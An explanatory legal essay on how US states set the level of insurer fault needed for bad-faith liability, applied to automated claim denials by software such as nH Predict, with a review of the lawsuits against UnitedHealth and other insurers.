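# Negligence or Intent: What Fault Should Make Insurers and Agencies Liable for Unreasonable Automated Denials

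## Why a wrongly refused claim can cost an insurer more than the claim

In the United States, bad faith is the legal term for an insurer's breach of its duty to handle claims fairly. In many states, a policyholder who proves bad faith can recover more than the unpaid benefit. These extra-contractual damages may include compensation for distress, legal fees and punitive damages. States disagree about how much fault the policyholder must prove. In some, unreasonable conduct is enough, while others also require proof that the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing the claim or recklessly ignored that possibility. Judges developed these rules with human adjusters in mind, who read claim files and decide what to pay. Insurers now give part of that work to software, as do government agencies that decide who qualifies for public benefits, and it is hard to apply a test of knowledge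 to a program.

### The rule before 1973

Until the early 1970s, American courts treated an insurer's breach of its policy much like any other breach of contract. The rule on damages came from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case in which a mill stood idle because a carrier was late delivering its broken crankshaft. The court refused to make the carrier pay for lost profits it had no reason to foresee. The case gave rise to the general principle that a party who breaks a contract owes only the losses both sides contemplated when they made it.

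*The Tort of Bad Faith in First-Party Insurance Transactions* (Henderson, 1992) describes what policyholders could recover. Courts compensated distress and knock-on financial loss only in exceptional circumstances. They generally did not award punitive damages, even for a deliberate breach, and each side paid its own lawyer whoever won. A shopkeeper whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for a fire might therefore lose the shop for lack of money, sue for years, win, and collect only the sum the policy had promised, less his lawyer's bill.

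*Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026) calls refusing a claim a one-sided gamble for the insurer. If the policyholder gives up, the insurer keeps the money. If the policyholder sues and wins, the insurer generally pays only what it already owed. *Standards of Liability for Bad Faith Refusal to Pay Benefits* (Goldberg, 1987) adds that the insurer has the use of the money in the meantime, and that delay pressures someone who has just suffered a loss to settle for less. Competition does little to correct this, because buyers can hardly tell in advance how an insurer will treat their claims and often cannot judge afterwards whether a refusal was justified.

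Even an honest insurer has little reason to spend money on preventing mistakes in its own favour if those mistakes cost it little.

### *Gruenberg v. Aetna*

Health, home and disability policies are first-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own losses. Liability insurance is third-party insurance, which pays people the policyholder has harmed. Courts first departed from the contract rule in third-party cases, because there the insurer controls the defence and the policyholder has little say. Suppose a driver has $100,000 of liability cover and the person he injured offers to settle for $90,000. If the insurer goes to trial instead and the jury awards $400,000, the driver is left owing $300,000. In 1958 and 1967, California's highest court held that an insurer that rejects a reasonable offer of this kind must pay the entire judgment.

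The Supreme Court of California took the step to first-party insurance in *Gruenberg v. Aetna Ins. Co* (1973). Jerome Gruenberg owned the Brass Rail, a cocktail lounge and restaurant in Los Angeles, which three insurers covered against fire for a total of $35,000. It burned in November 1969. According to his complaint, an adjuster working for the insurers told an arson investigator that Gruenberg had too much insurance, and within days he faced charges of arson and of defrauding an insurer. The insurers' lawyer then demanded that he answer questions under oath. Gruenberg's own lawyer had advised him to say nothing about the fire while the criminal case was open, and asked the insurers to wait. They refused, and denied the claim because he failed to appear. In January 1970 a magistrate dismissed the charges for lack of probable cause. Gruenberg then offered to answer the questions, but the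 insurers still would not pay. He sued, alleging that he had lost his business and that the insurers had hinted at arson to avoid paying.

The court held that the duty behind the settlement cases also applies to a policyholder's own claim, where it requires the insurer "not to withhold unreasonably payments due under a policy". The law imposes this duty whatever the policy provides, so breaking it is a tort, a civil wrong that allows wider damages than breach of contract. Gruenberg could therefore seek compensation for distress without showing that the insurers had behaved outrageously. His failure to appear did not release them from their duty to deal with him fairly. The court decided only that his complaint, if proved, described a wrong, so he had not yet won his case.

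One judge, Roth, dissented. He argued that a fire insurer does not take over its customer's defence as a liability insurer does, and that in California the legislature wrote the terms of fire policies. He thought the insurers had acted as any prudent insurer would on suspecting arson, by telling the investigators and asking the owner for an explanation.

The majority left the degree of fault unclear. It described the duty in terms of reasonableness, but it also wrote that an insurer is liable when it withholds payment "unreasonably and in bad faith", and it quoted with approval an earlier decision about payments withheld maliciously. Gruenberg had alleged a deliberate scheme, so the court did not need to decide whether carelessness would have been enough. By 1987 Goldberg counted a majority of American jurisdictions as recognising the new tort in some form. Five years later Henderson complained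 that courts had first treated it as an intentional wrong but had since extended it to reckless conduct, and perhaps to negligent conduct too.

### Degrees of fault

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim still has to pay the benefit, because liability for breach of contract does not depend on fault. It may owe more if it was at fault. Lawyers distinguish several degrees of fault, which a single example can illustrate. A pipe bursts and floods a kitchen. The policy covers sudden bursts but not slow leaks, and the insurer refuses to pay because it mistakes the burst for a slow leak.

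Under strict liability, an insurer that wrongly refused a claim would owe extra damages even if it had sent a competent plumber who examined the pipe and made an understandable mistake. An insurer is negligent if it does something a reasonable insurer would have avoided. For example, its adjuster might honestly believe the leak was slow but rely on one blurred photograph, when a careful insurer would have sent somebody to look. She is reckless if she notices a plumber's report in the file, realises that it may contradict her, and refuses the claim without opening the report. She acts with knowledge if she reads the report, sees that the claim is good, and refuses it anyway because she has paid out too much that month. The insurer intends harm if it refuses because it wants the owner, who has no kitchen and no savings, to become desperate enough to accept a third of the money.

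American courts mostly set the threshold for liability at one of two points on this scale. The negligence standard, also called the unreasonableness standard, makes the insurer liable in the case of the blurred photograph and anything worse. The knowledge-or-recklessness standard makes it liable only from the unopened report upwards. An insurer whose adjuster was careless but sincere is therefore liable only under the negligence standard.

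The word "intentional" does not help much here, although judges and lawyers often use it to describe this tort. Goldberg describes a 1982 Arizona decision that reasoned that almost anything an insurer does with a claim is an intentional act. That is true, but under the usual legal definition, a person intends a result only if they want it or are substantially certain that it will follow. An adjuster may refuse a claim on purpose without realizing that the refusal is groundless. It is more useful to ask what the insurer knew about its reasons. Software makes that harder to answer, because the reasons may be in a program that the adjuster has never examined.

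Neither standard amounts to strict liability, because both leave room for honest disputes. A claim is fairly debatable if a reasonable insurer could have doubted that it owed payment, and such doubt usually defeats a bad faith suit. If two competent plumbers disagree about the pipe, an insurer that relies on the one who supports its denial may lose in court and still owe only the benefit.

### What software does with a claim

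Health insurers have long used software on claims because they receive so many. The simplest programs compare the diagnosis code on a doctor's bill with the treatment code and flag the claim if the two do not match. Cigna's PXDX system, which has since led to lawsuits, reportedly works this way. Other tools predict how long a patient will need care. For example, nH Predict, also the subject of lawsuits, estimates the length of a stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility from information such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and ability to function.

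In home and car insurance, Schwarcz reports, companies have long used programs such as Xactimate to price repairs. Newer tools estimate damage from photographs and recommend whether to repair or replace an item or write off a car. Others flag claims that look fraudulent. Insurers also use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise claim files and draft letters to policyholders. These tools can affect the outcome of a claim without refusing it themselves. A low repair estimate leads to an underpayment, a fraud flag causes a delay, and a summary that leaves out a plumber's report may lead an adjuster to refuse the claim without knowing the report existed.

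These programs are of two kinds. A rules-based system applies conditions that people wrote beforehand, such as a list of the diagnoses that justify a given scan. A learned system makes predictions from data about past cases. The difference matters considerably for deciding fault. Someone at the insurer or its supplier chose each rule, and a court can ask what that person knew and why they chose it. No one chose the patterns in a learned system individually, and even the company using it may be unable to explain a particular result. Often that company did not build the system either. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* show that only 8 of 78 insurers using such systems developed them entirely in-house. The association of state insurance regulators compiled the results from answers due in January 2025.

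It also matters whether a program approves or denies claims, because the insurer bears the loss from a wrongful approval and so has a strong reason to find the error. The loss from a wrongful denial falls on the policyholder, who may not appeal, so the insurer can again gain from denying valid claims at little risk, now on a larger scale. Insurers tend to stress that they automate only approvals.

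Lemonade, an insurer that sells home, car and pet cover through an app, promised in a blog post (2021): "We have never, and will never, let AI auto-reject claims." Yet its claims bot, AI Jim, could reject them. Mind Matters (2021) reported that, according to a company spokesperson, the bot did so by following rules, and only artificial intelligence in the stricter sense was barred from the decision. That distinction might not reassure a customer whose claim was rejected. In its 2025 annual report to investors (*Form 10-K*), Lemonade said that roughly 55 percent of its claims were automated at the end of that year, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish. Schwarcz gives this as a share of approvals, but Lemonade refers to claims, and says elsewhere in the filing that AI Jim often pays or declines them within seconds. It does not break the 55 percent down into payments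 and refusals.

### How many insurers use it

The best figures on health insurers' use of AI come from an NAIC survey that sixteen states required 93 insurers to answer. Of these, 78 (84 percent) were using AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memorandum by the regulator in charge of the surveys (Humphreys, 2025), puts the figure at 92 percent when it includes companies that were planning or exploring such use. Earlier surveys, which also included planned or exploratory use, gave 88 percent for car insurers, 70 percent for home insurers and 58 percent for life insurers. These figures are hard to compare because the health and life surveys counted generalized linear models, an older statistical technique, and the car and home surveys did not. The surveys also took place at different times, and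 InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* quotes Humphreys acknowledging that this skews the results.

For prior authorization, the insurer's agreement in advance to cover a treatment, the survey separates approval from denial. Among the 76 insurers selling individual health policies, the answers were:

| Use of learned systems in prior authorization | Using, planning or exploring | Already in production |
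|---|---|---|
| To review requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| To review requests for denial | 9 | 4 |

NAIC's summary states that 12 percent of companies "use AI for denying prior authorizations", but that counts all nine companies, five of which were still doing research. The figures are also rough. In answer to a more general question in the same survey, only 18 insurers reported having any learned system for prior authorization in production, which is inconsistent with the figure of 29. The low number for denials also needs careful reading because the survey excluded programs that only apply fixed rules. An insurer that denied claims by code matching could truthfully answer that it used no AI to do so.

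Newer figures are scarce. DataSpring's *2025 Index AI Module*, based on data from health plans and providers, found that 44 percent of medical plans used AI for prior authorization in 2025 and 33 percent used it for claim payment. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a March briefing by the Kansas legislature's research office, still relied on the NAIC survey. Outside health insurance, Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) reports that State Farm, Allstate, Progressive and three other large insurers use AI in their daily underwriting and claims work. Use has probably grown a good deal since January 2025. But all these surveys count companies that have a tool, so they cannot show how many refusals began with one. Schwarcz notes that home and car insurers, and the firms that supply them, disclose little about how the tools fit into their claims work,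 so outsiders can rarely tell how much the human adjuster still decides.

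## How US states divide over the fault a policyholder must prove

Whether an adjuster or a program refuses a claim, the fault a policyholder must prove depends on the state. The states fall into roughly five groups. Arkansas requires something close to malice. Most states that allow a tort suit require knowledge or recklessness. In Texas the test is what the insurer should have known, and in a minority of states, including California and Hawaii, the policyholder must prove only that the insurer behaved unreasonably. In the remaining states the policyholder can bring a contract claim or seek a statutory penalty, but usually cannot sue in tort.

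The wording of a state's bad faith test is a better guide to the fault a policyholder must prove than the precedents behind it. *Hawaii's Bad Faith Insurance Law Is Heavily Influenced by California Case Law*, a post on the Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog, credits California with shaping the tort in almost nineteen states. But Alabama's highest court drew on the same kind of settlement cases as California's when it recognised the tort in 1981, and a year later it required proof that the insurer actually knew it had no good reason to refuse the claim.

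### Knowledge or reckless disregard

Most courts have copied the test that the Wisconsin Supreme Court set in *Anderson v. Continental Ins. Co.* (1978). The policyholder must show "the absence of a reasonable basis for denying benefits", and then the insurer's "knowledge or reckless disregard" of that absence. The first requirement is objective, because the jury asks what a reasonable insurer would have done with the same facts. The second concerns what this insurer knew, which insurers seldom admit, so the court let juries infer knowledge from reckless indifference to the facts or to the proof a policyholder had sent in.

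In *Travelers v. Savio* (1985), an injured worker asked Colorado's highest court to apply the negligence standard it already used for liability insurers, while the insurer argued for intentional or wilful conduct. The court adopted the same two-part test, requiring unreasonable conduct together with knowledge or reckless disregard, though a later Colorado statute penalises unreasonable delay without the second part. Iowa's court at first allowed only punitive damages, for malicious, illegal or immoral conduct. In *Dolan v. Aid* (1988) it adopted the Wisconsin test but criticised some of Wisconsin's reasoning. Nebraska adopted the test in 1991, arguing that insurers need wide latitude to investigate claims and resist false ones, and Vermont did so in 1995. Minnesota's legislature put both parts of the test into a statute that lets a judge award the policyholder an additional sum as costs.

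The test gives a good deal of protection to an insurer that pays part of a claim and disputes the rest. *One house fire, eighteen spreadsheets, zero bad faith* (Santiago, October 2026) describes Iowa homeowners who sent their insurer eighteen spreadsheets after a fire. The insurer had paid more than $450,000 during the claim and defeated their bad faith suit.

The *Anderson* test gives less protection to an insurer that discovers its own mistake. In a 2003 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, an accident had revealed an error in a policy, and the insurer, Tower, at first refused to correct the coverage retroactively. The trial judge found bad faith under *Anderson*, and a jury set punitive damages at $3.5 million. The dispute was mainly about what Tower should have done once it knew of the error. An insurer whose software has been making an error faces the same question once somebody notices.

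States that share the test still disagree about its first half. An insurer has a reasonable basis if the claim was fairly debatable, but courts differ on how much doubt that takes. In 1982 Alabama's court held that the tort claim ordinarily fails if the evidence on coverage is mixed enough to need a jury, so an insurer with one plausible witness is usually safe. Courts in Colorado, Iowa and Minnesota have rejected this rule, according to the notes to the American Law Institute's *Bad-Faith Performance of First-Party Insurance Contract*. Rhode Island's court abandoned it in 2002 as "unworkable and unjust". In *Peterson v. Western National* (2020), Minnesota's court also objected to insurers that select only the evidence in their favour. This matters for automated denials because an insurer might offer the program's output as its only evidence that a claim was debatable.

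### Ill will in Arkansas, actual knowledge in Alabama

In *Stevenson v. Union Standard* (1988) the Arkansas Supreme Court required policyholders to prove "affirmative misconduct" that was dishonest, malicious or oppressive. Negligence and bad judgment are not enough if the insurer acts in good faith. The court defined malice as a state of mind marked by "hatred, ill will or a spirit of revenge".

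A literal reading of this standard would excuse almost every insurer, because claims staff rarely act out of hatred and software cannot. But the court also let juries infer malice from conduct, and the standard has not been hard to meet. In *Columbia National v. Freeman* (2002), the court upheld a finding of oppressive conduct and ill will, though the American Law Institute reads the facts as mostly showing that the insurer had no reasonable basis for its actions.

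Alabama's test, set out in *National Security v. Bowen* (1982), is nearly as strict. The policyholder must prove that the insurer intentionally refused to pay, that it had no arguable reason to refuse, and that it either knew this or intentionally failed to find out whether it had a lawful reason. In 1999 the court also let juries infer knowledge or reckless disregard from reckless indifference to the facts, which brings Alabama close to Wisconsin.

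The alternative looks well suited to software that refuses claims nobody has examined, but it doesn't cover refusals that turn out to be right. In *State Farm v. Brechbill* (2013), the Alabama court held that a lawful reason for refusing the claim defeats a suit over the failure to investigate.

### Unreasonable conduct is enough

The Hawaii Supreme Court's *Best Place, Inc. v. Penn America Ins. Co.* (1996) is the clearest statement of the negligence standard. The court compared the tests used elsewhere and chose California's. A policyholder in Hawaii can recover compensation for an unreasonable delay in payment without showing that the insurer knew it was doing wrong or had a bad motive.

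California has since resolved most of the ambiguity in *Gruenberg*. In suits over a poor investigation, jurors decide whether the insurer acted "unreasonably, that is, without proper cause", under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2332. Bad Faith (First Party)* (2025). In *Jordan v. Allstate* (2007), a California appeal court thought Allstate had reasonably read an exclusion in a homeowner's policy, but still found a breach because the insurer had not considered whether another clause covered the damage. The same oversight is easy to build into a program that checks claims against a list of exclusions. Washington's courts go further and allow some suits even where the policy did not cover the loss, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *An Overview of the Distinct Categories of Bad Faith* (2025).

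In South Carolina, the remedy depends on the degree of fault. Under *Nichols v. State Farm* (1983), a policyholder who proves "bad faith or unreasonable action" by the insurer recovers her consequential losses, which can exceed the policy limit. To recover punitive damages, she must prove that the insurer acted wilfully or in reckless disregard of her rights.

The Texas test resembles Wisconsin's but belongs nearer to California's, because "should have known" is the language of negligence. In *Aranda v. Insurance Co. of North America* (1988), the state's highest court required proof that the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing or delaying payment and that it "knew or should have known" this. Even specialists use the Texas and Wisconsin wording interchangeably. In 2003 the insurance lawyer Douglas Richmond used "reasonably should have known" to describe the general American test,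 yet the American Law Institute cites him as agreeing with Wisconsin's *Anderson* decision.

In *Universe Life v. Giles* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court changed the test to whether the insurer knew or should have known that coverage was reasonably clear, which kept the negligence element. In 2012 it ended the tort for workers' compensation claims, the kind at issue in *Aranda*, but holders of other policies can still sue for it.

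New Mexico fits none of these groups well. The jury instruction on NMOneSource, the state's official legal database, describes a refusal for reasons that are "frivolous or unfounded" and unreasonable under the policy's terms. It does not require jurors to decide what the insurer knew, but "frivolous" suggests something worse than a careless mistake.

### Contract claims and capped penalties

Some courts never accepted that an insurer's refusal to pay is a tort. In 1980, the Michigan court applied the rule of *Hadley v. Baxendale* to a disability policy and refused damages for distress. The same year, the Kansas court decided that lawyers' fees and complaints to the regulator were sufficient remedies. The Maine court rejected the tort in 1993, although a Maine statute allows damages beyond the benefit in a contract suit. Illinois instead lets a judge penalize a "vexatious and unreasonable"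 refusal or delay by awarding legal fees and a further sum up to a statutory limit.

Whether a state treats the suit as contract or tort does not settle how much fault a policyholder must prove. In *Pickett v. Lloyd's* (1993), New Jersey's highest court declined to "make a tort out of what is really an unfulfilled promise" and kept the suit in contract. It still required the policyholder to prove that the insurer had no valid reason for delay and knew this or recklessly disregarded it, which put New Jersey in the same group as Wisconsin on fault. A 2022 statute, which Stempel discusses in the Rutgers law review, has since loosened the rule for drivers insured against accidents with uninsured or underinsured motorists, who can now sue over an unreasonable denial or delay.

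### Section 20A and its middle course

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements that summarise state law. Courts often follow them but are not bound by them. Earlier Restatements of Torts left out the first-party claim because it was too new. Section 20A of the third Restatement covers it.

Under the American Law Institute's test, an insurer is liable if it handled a first-party claim without a reasonable basis, if it knew this or recklessly disregarded it, and if the handling caused the policyholder harm for which tort law allows recovery. Handling includes slow or oppressive investigations and unjustifiably low offers as well as refusals.

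The test barely changed in drafting. Aylward (2023), in *And You Thought that the American Law Institute Was Done With Insurance?*, gives the August 2022 version, and the American Law Institute's *Bad-Faith Performance of First-Party Insurance Contract* (2023) already has the wording of the later draft. Members were due to vote in May 2023, but a dispute over an unrelated section on medical monitoring took up the time. They approved section 20A in 2024, subject to any amendments made at the meeting, according to the list of drafts in the Institute's *Torts*. They approved the whole volume on 19 May 2025. When the Institute announced this, it said that courts and lawyers may cite approved drafts as its official position until the final text appears. It was still preparing that text in spring 2026.

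In comment d the drafters call their test "a middle course" between courts that require ill will and courts that require only unreasonable conduct. They accept that policyholders need protection, but they do not want the threat of damages to push insurers into paying bad claims or deter them from investigating doubtful ones. They say most courts that recognise the tort already use this test, which seems right given the cases above.

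Section 20A may be nearer the strict end of what courts do than "middle" suggests. The drafters concede that courts requiring ill will are lenient about the evidence for it. If so, few courts are much stricter than section 20A in practice.

Under comment d, the knowledge of an employee or agent counts as the company's knowledge, because a company cannot know anything by itself. This rule works well when an adjuster reads a report and ignores it, but it is less clear how to apply it when no employee or agent ever looked at the claim.

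Wisconsin's court called the tort "an intentional one", and the Wisconsin State Law Library's *Bad Faith by Insurance Company* (2012) still lists the jury instruction under intentional torts. In comment f, the American Law Institute rejects both the intentional and negligence labels. The tort is not negligence, because the insurer must act knowingly or recklessly. It is not an intentional tort either, because an insurer that recklessly ignores the weakness of its reasons need not intend any harm. The Institute tells courts to accept the tort as a hybrid. The label matters because a juror who hears the word "intentional" might think recklessness is not enough.

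Aylward, an insurance lawyer and member of the Institute, complained that few of the section's advisers knew the field. He objected especially to a comment inviting courts to treat a breach of the state's claims-handling statute much as they treat a breach of a safety statute, which can establish negligence automatically. He found only two decisions cited for this and thought neither was much use. The later draft drops the comparison, and under it courts "may" consider the breach when they ask whether the insurer had a reasonable basis.

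### Why refusing to settle is different

Policyholders often have to prove less fault when their liability insurer turns down an offer to settle a case against them. Because of the policy limit, most courts ask only whether a reasonable insurer would have accepted the offer. The ALI Adviser's *The Insurer's Duty to Make Reasonable Settlement Decisions* reproduces a late draft of the American Law Institute's separate Restatement on liability insurance, which gives an example.

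Suppose a policy pays up to $75,000, and an injured person sues the policyholder and offers to settle for $45,000. The plaintiff has a 30 percent chance of winning and would probably be awarded $150,000, so the expected judgment is $45,000. The insurer can lose no more than $75,000 at trial, so its expected loss, leaving aside legal costs, is 30 percent of that, or $22,500. The other $22,500 of expected loss falls on the policyholder, who has no say in the decision. The offer therefore looks too high to the insurer, though it would seem fair to anyone liable for the whole judgment.

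The rule removes the temptation by requiring the insurer to decide as if it had to pay the entire judgment itself. An insurer can breach this duty even if it acts sincerely. In a variation on the example, an experienced adjuster honestly believes the injured person will come down to $35,000, but a jury may still find that a reasonable insurer would have taken the first offer. The drafters avoid the term "bad faith" for this duty. The policyholder can recover legal fees and punitive damages only by also passing the stricter two-part test.

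The argument from control does not apply when a homeowner claims on her own policy, as Judge Roth pointed out in *Gruenberg* and a federal appeals court did in a 1978 case under Indiana law. The argument from incentives applies rather better, because wrongly refusing a first-party claim is also a one-sided gamble for the insurer.

### Florida, and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Florida has moved the other way, even for settlement cases. Its statute lets people sue an insurer that did not try in good faith to settle when it "could and should have done so". *Bad Faith 2021 and Beyond* (Allen, Kornfeld et al., 2021) describes remedies that could exceed the policy limits and include damages for distress. In a health insurance case, the patient had to show that the insurer's bad faith kept her from necessary or timely care.

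In 2023 Florida's legislature provided that mere negligence alone does not amount to bad faith. The rule covers both statutory and judge-made bad-faith suits, over first-party and liability claims alike. According to *State of Play*, a newsletter from the insurance broker Lion Specialty, the same reform protects a liability insurer that offers the policy limit, or the amount demanded if that is less, within 90 days of receiving notice and supporting evidence. Legislators did not specify what a policyholder must prove beyond negligence. An insurer that honestly trusted a badly tested model can now cite the statute in its defence, while a policyholder can answer that she is complaining of more than one careless act.

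The other recent changes have mostly concerned settlements, remedies and who may sue, and not the fault a homeowner or patient must prove. Lion Specialty counts Georgia and Louisiana, which both passed reforms in 2025, among the states that have made bad faith harder to prove. Georgia's law tightened the rules on settlement offers with a deadline. Other states have widened the field of possible plaintiffs and defendants:

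- In 2026 Nevada's highest court let a second-layer insurer sue the primary insurer for turning down two settlement offers within the primary policy's limit.
- A federal court in Texas allowed claims under the state's insurance code against both an insurer and the outside firm that handled the claim for it. The ruling could matter to companies that run claims software for insurers.
- A federal court held that New York's suits over claims handling extend to liability policies, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Court Confirms New York Bad Faith Claims Reach Third-Party Coverage*.

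A bill pending in New York in January 2026 would let policyholders sue for compensatory and punitive damages. A South Carolina bill would presume bad faith in certain settlement disputes unless the insurer proved otherwise.

A Massachusetts case shows how much a finding of fault can add to what an insurer owes. John Rooney, a mason, fell from scaffolding on a Boston bridge, and in 2021 a jury awarded him $26.6 million. Interest raised the judgment to $45.49 million. In September 2025 a judge found that companies in the Liberty Mutual group had wilfully failed to investigate his claim and make a reasonable offer. State law then required her to at least double the judgment, to about $91 million, so the finding of wilfulness added more than $45 million. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Finds Law Restricts Her From Reducing 'Excessive' $91M Injured Worker Award*, reports that in August 2026 she refused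 to reduce the sum, although she called it "grossly excessive". Rooney was the injured party, not the policyholder, so this was a third-party case.

### One automated refusal under each test

In a variation on the flooded kitchen example, a machine-learning system decides the claim. The homeowner sends photographs, the system classifies the damage as a slow leak, and the insurer sends a refusal letter that afternoon without anyone inspecting the pipe, which had burst. She sues, and the court orders the insurer to pay for the repairs. It also finds that the claim was not fairly debatable, because any reasonable insurer would have sent a plumber. She has lost a lodger's rent too, and the dispute has made her ill with worry.

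In the first case, the system did well in testing and nobody at the insurer had reason to doubt it. In the second, six months earlier, a claims manager read an audit showing that the system often mistook bursts for leaks, and left it running to save money. The table gives the likely results in each case, on top of the repair bill.

| State | Nobody knew of the fault | The manager ignored the audit |
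|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Nothing more | Damages if the jury finds the manager's conduct dishonest or oppressive |
| Wisconsin, Colorado, Iowa | Probably nothing more in tort | Damages for lost rent and distress, perhaps punitive damages |
| Texas | Damages if the insurer should have known the claim was clearly good | The same, with an easier case to prove |
| Hawaii, California | Damages for lost rent and distress | The same, perhaps with punitive damages |
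| South Carolina | Damages for lost rent and other consequential loss | The same, plus punitive damages if the jury finds recklessness |
| Illinois | Legal fees and a capped penalty, if the judge finds the refusal vexatious and unreasonable | The same cap, with an easier case to prove |
| Michigan | No damages for distress | No damages for distress |

The choice of standard matters most in the first column. For the same loss and the same mistake by the insurer, the homeowner recovers for the rent and the worry in Honolulu but probably not in Milwaukee, unless she can persuade a jury that it was reckless to let a program refuse claims without any inspection.

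She would have a stronger case in Wisconsin if she had sent a plumber's report with the photographs and the system was not designed to read attachments. *Anderson* lets a jury infer knowledge from reckless indifference to "proofs submitted by the insured", and an insurer that sets up a process that never opens such proofs could at least be accused of that indifference. The insurer would answer that nobody decided to ignore her report.

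Buying the system from a supplier would not protect the insurer. Under the American Law Institute's comments, an insurer is liable for bad faith by independent contractors that process its claims, because it cannot delegate the duty. But the homeowner would still have to find a person, at the insurer or the supplier, who knew of the fault or recklessly ignored it.

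## What courts have done with suits over algorithmic denials

No court has yet decided what fault makes an insurer liable for an automated denial in the four most prominent suits over automated claims handling. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna, and two homeowners are suing State Farm. The main rulings so far concern which claims may go forward and which documents an insurer must hand over. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the law would give them a remedy, so nobody has yet proved in court what the software did.

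The question of fault has hardly come up, largely because federal law stops many people with health insurance from suing for bad faith.

### Patients who cannot sue for bad faith

ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, governs the health and disability plans of most private employers and displaces state laws that relate to them. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987), a Mississippi worker with a back injury sued an insurer that had stopped and restarted his disability payments several times. The Supreme Court held that ERISA displaced his bad faith claim. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the Court reached the same result for suits by members of employer plans under a Texas statute that in effect set a negligence standard, requiring health plans to use ordinary care in treatment decisions.

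Patients in employer health plans can sue in federal court for the benefit itself and ask a judge to order the plan to change its practices. They cannot recover punitive damages or compensation for distress. A patient wrongly refused a scan can recover its price and perhaps her legal fees, so the insurer has almost as little to lose as it did under the contract rule before 1973.

Medicare Advantage members face a similar bar. Since 2003, the federal standards for these plans have superseded "any State law or regulation" on the same subject, except state licensing and solvency rules. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which decided UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss the case against it, Judge John Tunheim concluded that the statute can displace judge-made law, such as the bad faith tort, as well as enacted rules. The Supreme Court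 had read similar words in a boat safety statute as covering only enacted rules. Tunheim distinguished that statute because it displaced "a law or regulation" and expressly preserved common law claims, while the Medicare statute has the broader word "any" and no such exception.

Medicare Advantage members must normally finish a four-stage appeals process before a court will hear them. A patient first appeals to an outside review organisation, then asks it to reconsider, then goes before an administrative law judge and finally before the Medicare Appeals Council.

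### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a Medicare Advantage member in Wisconsin, went into hospital in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that someone appealed for him after it denied coverage, and that it did not cover the services he received afterwards. He has since died, and his estate is one of several plaintiffs who sued in November 2023 and want to represent other members in a class action.

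According to the plaintiffs, nH Predict makes its forecast by comparing the patient with similar patients. They say that UnitedHealth's staff follow the forecast whatever the patient's own doctor recommends, and that the company threatens to dismiss employees who depart from it. They argue that UnitedHealth must have known the tool was unreliable because more than 90 percent of appeals against its denials succeed. UnitedHealth denies this.

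The allegation about staff targets comes from the health news site STAT. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* summarizes STAT's report that, according to internal documents, managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the forecast number of days. For a patient expected to need 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the plaintiffs can prove the target existed, it may matter more than anything about the model, because an inaccurate forecast could be an honest mistake, but someone at the company would have chosen to hold staff to it.

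UnitedHealth has described its use of nH Predict in different ways. Judge Tunheim noted that the company, in its court papers, denied using the tool at all. InsuranceNewsNet quotes the company calling it "a guide". According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, Optum, the UnitedHealth business that owns the tool's maker, naviHealth, says that nH Predict supports care and that qualified doctors decide what is medically necessary. These accounts are consistent only if the company's denial in court meant that it did not use the tool to decide coverage.

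The February 2025 ruling first addressed the appeals process, which no plaintiff had completed. Judge Tunheim excused the plaintiffs, mainly because he had to take as true their allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got near the final stage. Together, those practices would make it almost impossible for anyone to complete the process. He also accepted that paying later could not undo the harm to patients who had gone without care.

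The judge dismissed five of the seven claims, including the one for bad faith, because federal law displaced them. He wrote that to find UnitedHealth liable for bad faith, he would have to decide whether denying coverage was reasonable and whether using nH Predict to do so was reasonable, even though the claim seemed at first to depend only on the company's motives. Federal rules already cover how Medicare Advantage plans make these decisions, so state law could not be used to judge them. Claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes that require reasonable claims handling failed for the same reason. Reasonableness is the central question about fault, and under this ruling the plaintiffs could not litigate it through a state bad faith claim.

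The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about members' care. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise by reading the documents and finding out who made the decisions, without deciding whether any denial was reasonable. Judge Tunheim later confirmed that the surviving claims cover only breaches of those documents, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

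The law firm DLA Piper (2025) thinks this reasoning opens the way to other suits over Medicare Advantage, provided the plaintiffs attack only the mismatch between an insurer's use of AI and its contract. The opening is probably narrow, because an insurer whose documents said that software helps decide claims would be much harder to sue in this way, even if its software were worse.

UnitedHealth next tried to limit the evidence. It asked to begin with a single question, whether it had used nH Predict instead of doctors on the named plaintiffs' own claims. The court refused, and on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce a wide range of documents, some going back to January 2017. According to ArentFox Schiff, they include:

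- its policies and staff training on care after a hospital stay, and its analyses of nH Predict;
- the savings it expected on these claims when it bought naviHealth;
- performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who worked on them;
- material from its internal AI review board, including the members' names;
- contact details for the staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members.

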